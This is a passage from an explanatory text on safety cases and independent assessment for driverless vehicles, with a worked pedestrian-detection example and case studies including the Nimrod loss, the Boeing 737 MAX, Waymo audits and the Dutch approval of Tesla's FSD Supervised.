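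Both notations let authors link a claim directly to evidence without describing the reasoning. Adelard allows this where the approach is straightforward or familiar to readers. Feakins and colleagues object to a published safety case for an AI model that omits the reasoning behind its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Leaving it out is harmless for a claim that the horn works, but a broad claim about behaviour needs an explanation of why the tests are enough.

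Neither notation guarantees that an argument is true, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out about GSN. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings several yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

### One branch: pedestrians at night

Suppose the maker wants to claim that its taxis avoid pedestrians at night. No car can avoid a person who steps out two metres ahead, so the maker instead claims that a taxi driving at night at up to 60 km/h, within its operating conditions, stops before it reaches a pedestrian who is in its path and in view at 50 metres. The claim allows at most 2 failures in 100,000 such encounters. The safety case needs a separate branch about slowing down to cover pedestrians who appear at shorter range, for instance from behind a van.

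The argument is causal. The sensor has to capture the pedestrian, the learned detector has to recognise a person in the image, and the brakes have to stop the car in the remaining distance. The car also has to avoid conditions in which any of these steps would fail. All the figures are invented. At 60 km/h, the taxi covers 8.3 metres in the half-second between the first usable image and the start of braking. Braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs another 27.8 metres, so it stops after about 36 metres, with 14 metres to spare.

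| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The camera gives a usable image of a pedestrian at 50 metres under normal street lighting | Track measurements with dummies in light and dark clothing, through clean and dirty lenses |
| Learned detector | Given a usable image, the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000 | 300,000 independent test encounters without a miss |
| Braking | The car stops within 36 metres of the first usable image on a wet road | Repeated wet-road stops with worn tyres and a full load |
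| Operating limits | The car drives at 60 km/h only where light and grip are good enough for the other claims to hold, and otherwise slows or stops | Survey of the city's street lamps; tests in which engineers switch lamps off or make the road slippery |

The detector's evidence appears to meet its claim exactly, because the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 300,000, or 1 in 100,000. The other 1 in 100,000 in this branch is for failures elsewhere.

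A reviewer then asks when the cameras recorded the encounters. Hodge and colleagues describe a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then used at night, when brightness and contrast differ. The reviewer finds the same problem in the taxi's detector and its tests, since 270,000 of the encounters took place in daylight. The remaining 30,000 support only the claim that the detector misses at most 1 such pedestrian in 10,000 at night. If each taxi meets one a night, the fleet has 182,500 encounters a year, and the upper limit on misses rises from about 2 a year to 18.

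The objection undercuts the claim but does not show that it is false. Even if the brakes are good, the maker cannot rely on the branch without better evidence for this claim, because the branch needs all four claims.

The engineers therefore collect more recordings until they have 300,000 night-time encounters. The detector misses 9 people, most of them in dark clothing. That is 3 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 5.7, so the evidence now rebuts the claim. Driving more slowly would help if the detector recognised these people late, but not if it never recognised them. The maker could add a thermal camera, which picks up body heat, and repeat the tests. Meanwhile, it could run the taxis only by day.

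### Methods for learned components and whole systems

A learned detector needs its own safety case, which supports the safety case for the car. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a six-stage method for building one. The method runs alongside development, and at the end of each stage the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern.

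The work starts with scoping, which derives the detector's safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole car. In one of the guidance's examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The requirements stage turns this into something engineers can measure in the model's output. The model draws a box around each pedestrian it detects, and the box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The size matters if the car judges distance from the height of the box, because a box 10% too tall makes a person at 50 metres seem to be at about 45. This requirement covers only the boxes the model draws, so another has to limit how many pedestrians it misses.

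In the data stage, the team specifies, collects and checks the images. A requirement for enough night scenes in both the training and the test data would have prevented the reviewer's objection. The team then trains the model and records the reasons for its choices. Hodge and colleagues call for verification by independent testers, with data that the developers could not use in training. In the deployment stage, the team installs the model in the car and tests it there. After a failure at any point, the team may have to return to an earlier stage, even to the requirements.

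*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 items of safety evidence from the process. That is a lot of work for one component, but the list makes gaps easy to find.

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that ends before the model goes into use. It also depends on the requirements from the whole-car analysis being correct. If that analysis wrongly concluded that 30 metres of detection range was enough, a detector could meet every AMLAS requirement and the taxi would still hit people on wet roads.

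Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative, eight-stage method. It derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. The taxi maker could use SACE to work out how far ahead the car must see, and AMLAS to show that the detector sees that far. SACE is meant for environments that are complex but known, so it suits a taxi service on mapped streets better than a car that may drive anywhere.

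### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the case depends on ten claims, all of which must hold, and the authors are 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. With a hundred such claims it would be 37%. To be 99% sure of all ten together, the authors would have to be about 99.9% sure of each.

Independence makes less difference here than one might expect. If no more than one of the ten claims could be wrong at once, the total would be exactly 90%. If the claims were either all right or all wrong, perhaps because they relied on the same traffic survey, it would be 99%. None of these figures allows for a necessary claim that nobody wrote down. A total of 90% means there is one chance in ten that the argument fails somewhere, not that one journey in ten ends in a crash. The taxis might be safe even if the argument fails.

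The people writing a safety case also have no reliable way to arrive at the 99%. NASA (2016) examined methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found little evidence that they work, along with examples where they give implausible results. The 90% calculation is a good reason to distrust long chains of claims, but it is a poor basis for putting "90% confidence" on a certificate.

Assurance 2.0, a newer approach to safety cases, puts the logic before the numbers. People writing a case look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt any part of it. They must either show by closer analysis that a defeater is unfounded, or change the system or the argument to remove it. They record both the doubt and the answer so that nobody has to repeat the work. They can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. For example, an engineer who had to argue that the taxis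 hit pedestrians at night would soon ask how many of the test images were taken at night.

Some doubts remain after this search. The taxi might have two separate brake circuits, for example, and both could fail on the same journey. The people writing the safety case must judge whether such residual doubts are small enough to accept. Assurance 2.0 uses probabilities for this judgement, and for deciding how much effort to put into a less critical system, but only once the argument is sound.

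### Leveson's criticisms

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, advised the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were recommending safety cases as the remedy. She studied safety cases and argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She summarised the argument in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list message that takes its title from a newspaper article.

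Her main objection is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so, and reviewers may come to share their bias. She prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

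Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, concede that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. They reject other criticisms because these rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever write the case at the end of development. The search for objections in Hawkins's procedure should help counter confirmation bias, but people are poor at finding fault with their own work, which is one reason to have outsiders review the case.

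It is less clear that prescriptive rules avoid the bias. In a follow-up message to the *NYTimes* discussion, Leveson (2014) maintained that a required process leaves the applicant no choice about what to tell the regulator. Ladkin (2014) later asked why the people who certify civil aircraft would not have the same bias. Somebody also had to choose the process, and according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the committee that writes a standard in effect constructs a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, usually without recording the argument. Prescriptive rules work well where a long history shows which precautions matter. Driverless taxis have a short history, and meeting the aviation rule on code coverage provides almost no evidence about how a neural network will behave.

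Leveson's practical objections are harder to answer. Regulators cannot be experts in every kind of argument a company might submit, and few people who could do the job would accept a government salary. She wrote that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, Norway had about 100 staff for 105 installations, and the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. A country that adopts safety cases without paying for reviewers may end up with less oversight than under fixed rules. She also reported that some American companies favoured safety cases as a way to escape strict procedures.

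### Nimrod and paper safety

The Nimrod aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, had been through every formal step in the safety process. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) records that BAE Systems and a defence ministry team drew up its safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The participants signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session.

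The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the fuselage where the fire broke out. A driverless taxi company could easily assume its cars are safe for the same reason after a few million uneventful kilometres.

Defenders of safety cases, including Haddon-Cave himself, reply that the work was at fault, not the method. He calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and his review concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft. This defence is fair only if organisations can be relied on to do the work well, but he found similar faults in military safety cases generally, which also tended to give trivial and catastrophic hazards equal attention.

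He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the defence ministry considered the idea and rejected it. His proposed change to the argument matters more than the name. He wanted authors to argue that they have controlled the risks, and to say where work remains.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

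Nobody has shown that safety cases are effective. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, call the evidence for their value poor and consider accounts of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners.

It is hard to tell whether safety cases reduce major accidents, partly because such accidents are rare. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites work by Sujan and Habli on this problem, and on how much practice differs between industries. Suppose a country has 100 chemical plants and, without safety cases, each has a major accident once in 1,000 years on average. The country would have about five accidents in 50 years. If safety cases halved the rate, it would have two or three, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Companies also publish few of their safety cases,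 and no company will build the same system twice to compare methods.

National statistics do not establish whether safety cases work better than prescriptive rules. Britain has a good record on safety at work, but Leveson points out that this record predates safety cases by at least a century. Her own example, civil aviation, has an excellent record under prescriptive rules, but it also differs from other industries in many other ways, so the rules may not explain its record.

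The evidence for most other safety activities is no better. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with the alternatives, and to study how writing one changes what engineers do. The benefit may come from having to think the system through, in which case generating the document automatically would remove it. It is reasonable to require a safety case for driverless taxis, but not to count its existence as evidence of safety.

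### Signs of a weak case

A reader without specialist knowledge can still notice signs of many of the faults. Several of these signs come from Kelly's list of common traps, which Haddon-Cave recommends, and others follow from the procedure and the Nimrod findings.

- The top claim is that "the taxi is safe", with no software version, streets, speed limit or acceptance criterion.
- The case contains no serious objections and admits no remaining doubt.
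- A broad claim leads straight to a test report, and the report covers different conditions, such as daylight.
- The text admits that something does not work as intended and then explains at length why this is acceptable. Often the company has found a redesign too expensive.
- A statement that the company has dealt with all identified hazards refers the reader to the hazard log, where some entries are still open.
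- A pinched finger in a door gets as many pages as an undetected pedestrian.
- The remote assistants and mechanics have never heard of the document. Very few of the people at the Nimrods' home base knew that theirs existed.
- The last revision is older than the software now in the cars.

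## Having the evidence assessed independently

Any careful reader can notice that a safety case leaves out the software version, but it takes an assessor to find out whether the taxi maker really recorded 300,000 night-time encounters with pedestrians and counted them properly. Under the *Code of practice for independent safety assessors (ISAs)* from the IET, a British engineering institution, the assessor judges whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system meets them. Both judgements are important because a detector can perfectly meet a requirement that was wrong to begin with. The people who design, develop or operate the system take no part in either judgement.

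### What an assessor does

The assessor first decides how closely to examine the safety case. According to the ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), this depends on how much harm the system could do and how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors. The risk figure in the safety case cannot determine the level of scrutiny, because a case that wrongly put the risk near zero would then get the least. New technology, complex software and an inexperienced maker all call for more scrutiny, as does a very experienced maker, because its staff may have become complacent.

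The assessor then chooses how many strands of the argument to examine, and how far to trace each one towards the underlying evidence. For a modest variant of an established product, a sample may be enough. Britain's aviation authority, the CAA, may stop after its initial assessment if the risk is in the lowest grades. A driverless taxi is new and complex, so the assessor should examine the whole argument, in most depth where a mistake could kill someone. The ISA Working Group's examples show how much the work can vary.

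| Material | Light check | Rigorous check |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | See whether the answer is plausible | Repeat them, try a different method and vary the assumptions |
| Tests | See whether the results are plausible | Examine whether the tests fit the claim, what they covered and how engineers ran them |
| List of hazards | Look through it informally | Search systematically for missing and incorrect entries |
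| Protection against hazards | Confirm that it exists for selected hazards | Examine the argument and evidence for every hazard |

At the taxi company, the assessor audits the organisation by comparing its written procedures with its records and with what staff say they do. The assessor then challenges the argument, for instance by asking why the detector tests assume street lighting when the city's own survey found that some streets have none.

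Then the assessor traces some claims back to the raw data. Suppose the maker states that its detector missed nobody in 300,000 night-time encounters, and the assessor watches recordings of 300 picked at random. If all 300 match the maker's labels, the 3/n rule puts the share of wrong labels below about 1%. That is decent evidence of careful record-keeping, but a few misses could still be hidden in the data. Nine misses would be enough to refute a claim of 1 in 100,000, and a random sample of 300 has less than a 1% chance of including any of them. So the assessor should also check recordings where misses are likely, such as those in which the laser scanner registered a person and the camera did not, and those that engineers removed from the test set.

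The assessor also repeats selected tests, preferably on a car from the production line and with instruments the maker does not control. Some authorities, such as the Dutch one, run their own tests.

The assessor records each fault as a finding, such as that the engineers counted a single pedestrian waiting at a kerb as twelve separate encounters. The maker can correct the count, collect more data or narrow its claim, and the finding stays open until the assessor has checked the result. The ISA Working Group lets the client comment on a draft report but not veto it or require changes. It also wants the assessor to be able to raise a serious concern with more senior people than usual.

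Much of the assessment of driverless cars still depends on discretion. An approval manager at Applus+ IDIADA says that regulators generally lack experience with actual cases and that the final decision is always subject to the assessor's interpretation.

### Internal, paid and public assessment

Internal reviewers have the best access but the least independence. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's method, which scores each claim for procedural support, meaning that the company has specified a process, and implementation support, meaning that people have applied it. For sensor cleaning at the taxi depot, a written schedule would be procedural support and cleaning records would be implementation support. Reviewers score the state of the evidence separately. Waymo uses the results mainly internally, to decide what to improve, and Schnelle and colleagues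 do not regard them as conclusive on their own.

Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, has gone a step further by publishing the framework behind its decision to launch. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company adds up the risks from hardware, software and operations and compares the total with human crash data. A Zoox vice president said that 3 million miles of driving had given "quite a high confidence" in the prediction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 11 injury crashes over that distance, at the rate Waymo uses for its own cities, so the record could expose a badly wrong prediction about injuries but provides almost no evidence about deaths. Axios points out that publication lets outside experts criticise the framework but is not independent certification.

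A paid outside assessor brings experience from other companies. The cost is bearable. If four assessors each spent 120 days on the taxi at €1,200 a day, the bill would be €576,000, or about €1,150 per car. The assessors' access is a bigger problem because it depends on the contract. IET's *Guidance on the procurement of independent safety assessors* warns that a contract that does not permit an adequate assessment may compromise safety.

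Outside assessors may also compromise their independence by advising the company they assess, as IET's *What is independent safety assurance* cautions. According to Wasson, in *Torc partners with EdgeCase to develop comprehensive driverless safety case*, the self-driving truck developer Torc has hired the consultancy Edge Case Research both to help develop its safety case and to conduct "independent assessments" of the framework behind it. Using separate teams could reduce the conflict, but Edge Case would still have a commercial reason to avoid condemning work it had helped with.

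An authority has legal powers and no client to lose, but it may see less than an internal reviewer does. HORIBA MIRA propose that the regulator receive a safety case report rather than the full case, which may be too large to scrutinise. This is practical, but the maker then chooses what to summarise, so the authority needs the right to demand anything in the full case.

| | Cost | Access | Independence |
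|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Low, since staff already know the car | Everything, including abandoned designs | Weak: reviewers and engineers share managers and a launch date |
| Paid outside assessor | Moderate; the maker pays | Whatever the contract allows | Better, but the maker chooses the assessor and may not hire it again |
| Authority's examination | High for the authority, which may recover it through fees | Legal power to demand evidence, often starting from a summary | Strongest, though political pressure and reliance on the maker's experts can weaken it |

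### Assessing a fleet's safety case in stages

Driverless cars change too often for a single final assessment to be enough. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes a staged method that regulators, operators and developers could use. The assessor first examines the argument by tracing it to safety cases that experts have already reviewed, then evaluates the quality of the evidence. This order saves work because even excellent test data cannot make up for an argument that omits a hazard. Wagner has applied the method to safety cases from several developers, who refined them during development.

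The comparison should be good at catching omissions. If the reference case covers passengers who fall while getting out and the taxi maker's case does not, the assessor will notice. But if neither case mentions flooded underpasses, the comparison won't reveal the gap. Its value therefore depends heavily on who wrote the reference case. Wagner's main example is the Open Autonomy Safety Case, which Wagner and Carlan presented in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024) while working at Edge Case Research. Torc's safety assessments also follow the firm's guidance. Edge Case Research has thus supplied the benchmark, helped a client meet it and assessed the result.

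Repeated rounds of review create a similar difficulty, because after three rounds of comments an assessor is partly judging changes that he or she suggested. The ISA Working Group allows reviews of drafts to inform the final assessment but does not count them as part of it. A maker could also bring in a second assessor for the final version. Wagner has used the method with several companies, which suggests that it is workable, but a better test would be to plant known faults in a safety case and count how many the assessors find.

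### What published audits have covered

In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies. For remote assistance, they examined training and working practices and spent several days watching operations. Waymo reports that both programmes conformed to guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium, and that the safety case programme also satisfied an international standard on assurance cases.

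The audits covered processes. Waymo's announcement gives no driving results, no list of findings and no figure for how often remote assistants answer wrongly. The audit criteria also came partly from the industry. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025), which appears to be the guidance the auditors used, came out only a month before the announcement. Waymo's head of safety best practices had said a year earlier that the company had spent years "informing industry best practices".

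An earlier TÜV SÜD review did include the car's behaviour, but it covered only Waymo's programme for working with emergency services. According to Waymo (2024), the assessors took part in closed-course tests of whether the car could follow an officer's instructions and handle an active accident scene.

On 12 January 2026, two months after the remote assistance audit, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant, who answered that this was not a school bus with active signals. The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings by the American accident investigators, published in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes before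 Waymo's recall in December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

Well-trained people make mistakes, so one wrong answer does not prove that the audit was careless. But a process audit does not measure how often assistants are wrong. If each of the 500 taxis asks four questions a day and assistants get one in a thousand wrong, the fleet receives two wrong answers daily. An assessor could estimate the error rate by comparing a few thousand answers with the video, and could test whether the car rejects bad advice. Outsiders cannot work out even how many questions the fleet asks. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a critic of the industry, reports that seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often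 remote staff intervene. It also found no federal standards for remote assistance, so an auditor has little except industry guidance to apply.

In April 2025 Automated Warehouse's *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD* reported that the trucking company Gatik had received "independent validation" of two phases of its safety programme. A corrected press release from Gatik (2025) called the review "a preliminary assessment" of its approach and a progress checkpoint, but a buyer who saw only the headline might have thought that TÜV SÜD had approved the trucks. The full plan, set out in Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025), has six parts, including cybersecurity, safety culture and conformity with UL 4600.

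Assessors can observe a driverless car on the road as well as review its safety documents. In June 2026, Germany's association of testing organisations tried out an on-road check of a university's driverless research car in Berlin, according to Auto Bild's *Autonomes Fahren*. A useful published audit would combine such a check with a review of the safety case, and would list the software version, the evidence sampled and the findings, including which remain unresolved.

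### Accreditation: checking the assessors

Accreditation is a formal finding that an assessor is competent and impartial enough for a stated kind of work. An accreditation body reviews the assessor's procedures and staff qualifications, visits its offices and watches it carry out an assessment. It returns periodically and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with the assessors it accredits. These national bodies evaluate one another. Vehicle assessors must also be designated by an approval authority.

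The law usually requires assessors to be independent. *The Pressure Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016*, for example, bar a British assessment body, its top managers and its assessing staff from activities that may conflict with their independence of judgement.

Accreditation applies to a stated scope, so accreditation for brake tests does not show that a laboratory can judge a neural network. Assessors and accreditation bodies both lack agreed methods for judging driving software. An accreditation body can therefore check that an assessor follows its own procedure consistently, but it has little basis for saying that the procedure is good enough.

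Official standing also does not guarantee a thorough inspection. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, an assessor officially designated under EU law, certified its quality system. The European Court of Justice recorded in 2017 that the assessor had made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and had never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The EU now requires unannounced audits of medical device makers.

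### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented failure of delegated assessment is the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing wanted the plane to handle like earlier 737s so that airlines would not have to retrain pilots in simulators. But the MAX's larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up at steep angles, so Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

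The first version of MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and moved the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the need for one of the two signals, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down hard, and do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

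Boeing did not revise the hazard assessment it had given to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its engineers had rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because they assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not share this with the FAA.

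American law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. The transport department's inspector general found that the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX by November 2016. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated roles. The inspector general also found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

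A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a false sensor reading had repeatedly triggered MCAS. An assessor who compared the hazard assessment with the current design would have found 0.6 degrees in the assessment and 2.5 degrees in the design. Comparing them is ordinary assessment work, but nobody responsible for it had both documents and enough independence to insist on an answer.

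A committee of experts appointed by the transport secretary defended delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the system was effective. The FAA had also told Congress that doing all the work itself would take 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 therefore kept delegation but restricted it. For large aircraft makers, the FAA must approve each employee who performs delegated work, and managers may not interfere with that work. The FAA must itself review assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating findings on critical design features. Makers must disclose how systems like MCAS work and can fail, and must have a safety management system.

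The Act also set up an expert panel to review Boeing. The panel reported in February 2024 that a reorganisation had reduced the opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against employees with delegated roles, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and lay-off rankings. The law seems to have helped, without making these employees fully independent of Boeing.

### Conflicts of interest and their remedies

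The most obvious fault is that the company being assessed pays the assessor, and this is also the fault with the best evidence for a remedy. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator on an experiment, published in 2013, that changed this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show which mattered most. A false pollution figure is also easier to detect, by taking a second reading, than a lenient judgement about a safety case. Still, an authority could assign assessors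 to makers of driverless taxis in this way, and the question of who should choose and pay also arises for private verifiers of AI models.

An assessor who works with the same company for a long time can become less strict, even without a dispute over fees. Financial audit firms rotate the partner in charge for this reason. ICAEW's *2025 Code of Ethics and auditor independence* describes a further rule that a partner who has rotated off must wait two years before becoming the audit's quality reviewer. Rotation would be harder for driverless cars, because a new assessor may need months to understand the system and few people could take over.

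That shortage of experts has no quick remedy. Authorities can share specialists across borders. They can also charge makers for assessment time, as Britain's nuclear regulator does, and use the money to pay salaries closer to the industry's. Higher pay would probably help with recruitment, but it would not produce people who already have extensive experience assessing systems such as driverless fleets.

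Late findings create schedule pressure. The ISA Working Group notes that a negative finding may require changes to the system when there is very little time to make them. It recommends agreed dates for handing over documents, early warnings about possible problems and spare time in the plan. These steps are sensible, but the maker still sets the launch date. In a 2016 internal survey at Boeing, 39% of respondents with delegated roles perceived potential undue pressure, so protecting such employees from managers matters at least as much as planning. An authority can go further by refusing to set an approval date until the maker has closed all serious findings.

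A company can mislead even a competent and independent assessor by withholding information. The proposed remedies are a legal duty to disclose, unannounced visits, direct access to raw data and protection for employees who report concerns. Penalties come late. In 2021, nearly two years after the second crash, Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA about MCAS. For the taxi maker, a more useful safeguard would be a standing right for the assessor to search the company's test logs, including runs left out of the safety case.

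## When no existing rule fits: exemptions and sandboxes

A new car design may break rules written for older ones, or existing rules may not cover it. For example, a taxi without a brake pedal fails a standard that requires one, however well it stops. In either case, an authority can grant an exemption, which permits the product's sale on proof of equivalent safety. If nobody can prove equivalence yet, the authority can supervise a limited trial in a regulatory sandbox.

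### Article 39 of the EU's vehicle law

Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the basis of ordinary EU type approval, covers new technology that conflicts with one or more of the technical rules. The maker must apply to the approval authority of one member state, explain the conflict, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and supply test results proving at least the same protection as the rule provides. The maker therefore has to work out what the rule achieves. For example, a rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel keeps them ready to steer, so a hands-off system needs evidence that its drivers are just as ready.

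If the authority is satisfied with the proof, it may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and must send the file to the European Commission and the other member states. Any of those states can choose to accept the approval by writing to the authority.

Approval for the whole EU needs a Commission decision, on which the member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. The decision can include restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles, and the approval lasts at least 36 months.

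If the Commission formally refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. If the committee reaches no qualified majority for or against, the Commission cannot adopt the decision. The six months run only from a formal refusal, so the provisional approval would presumably continue while the Commission looked for a compromise.

After a favourable decision, the Commission must start adapting the rules to the new technology. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer can use the technology. The states' vote on one company's product therefore largely decides what the next general rule will allow.

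### Tesla's FSD Supervised

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver assistance system and is not autonomous. It steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways, but the driver must watch the road, be ready to take over at once, and remains legally responsible. Its approval therefore says little about whether a car with nobody at the wheel is safe. It is still the most closely contested recent use of Article 39. (Ford had already used the article for hands-off driving on motorways, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.)

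Traficom describes three ways in which Tesla's system departs from the existing rules. The driver may let go of the wheel, which the rules otherwise allow only on motorways. The car may match the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. And the end-to-end system handles steering, speed and so on as a single unit, whereas some rules assume a separate function for each.

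RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after examining the system for more than 18 months. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. It compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it, and its data experts checked Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW also requires monthly rather than yearly safety reports from Tesla.

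The 1.8 million km could not establish equivalent safety on their own. At the rate assumed earlier, one injury crash per million km, human drivers would have about two injury crashes over that distance, with a 17% chance of having none. The comparison also depends on who drove. Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland. If that was also true of the trials in RDW's data, trained employees drove the test cars while ordinary owners drove the comparison cars. RDW does not explain how it dealt with this.

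RDW also weakened its conclusion. In its first explanation, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it called the system "at least as safe", which is all that Article 39 requires.

### What 24 million kilometres can show

By mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents", according to RDW. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such incidents is

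3 ÷ 24,000,000 km = 125 per billion km

The meaning of this figure depends on what counts as a relevant incident, which RDW does not define. If only deaths count, the record shows very little, because the limit is 25 times the illustrative human rate of 5 deaths per billion km. If every injury crash counts, the record is impressive, since human drivers would have had about 24. RDW might also count only incidents that it blames on the system, in which case comparing the record with all crashes by human drivers would be unfair.

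At best, the figure describes the car and an attentive driver together. It would not show how often the driver had to correct the system. The drivers were also new to the system, with an average of only 600 km per car, and people tend to pay less attention as they come to trust a machine.

### Objections and replies

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping EU law already requires. It cited American research that found no convincing evidence of such a benefit from assisted driving. It also asked how hands-off driving affects reaction times, whether anyone had tested the system at night, and how RDW had assessed drivers' overreliance after months of use.

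RDW answered some of this in its June explanation. It described monthly reporting and tests in busy cities and extreme weather, but gave no reaction times or results on overreliance. RDW points out that makers share commercially sensitive information with it, which limits what it can publish. That may justify withholding Tesla's software design, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the results of RDW's own tests. Without those results, outsiders cannot check the proof of equivalence that the exemption depends on.

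ETSC also pointed to American investigations into whether the system runs red lights and fails to warn drivers when its cameras are impaired. RDW had already said in its first explanation that the European and American versions use different software and are not comparable. This is a fair reason not to apply American crash figures to Europe, but it does not show that the European version is free of the same faults.

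Separately, Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given misleading safety statistics to RDW and other authorities. The Dutch infrastructure minister accepted that people could question the figures but told parliament that they had not formed the basis of the approval, according to Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. RDW did use other data from Tesla, though it says it independently validated how the company collected them.

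Sweden objected to a feature of Tesla's system that let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the detected speed limit. A car could therefore travel at 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street, which would more than double its braking distance. In a letter of 30 April, reported by Claims Journal (2026), the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against approval unless Tesla removed the feature. Estonian and Danish officials replied that the driver remains responsible. The margin still makes speeding easier, even if the driver is liable for it.

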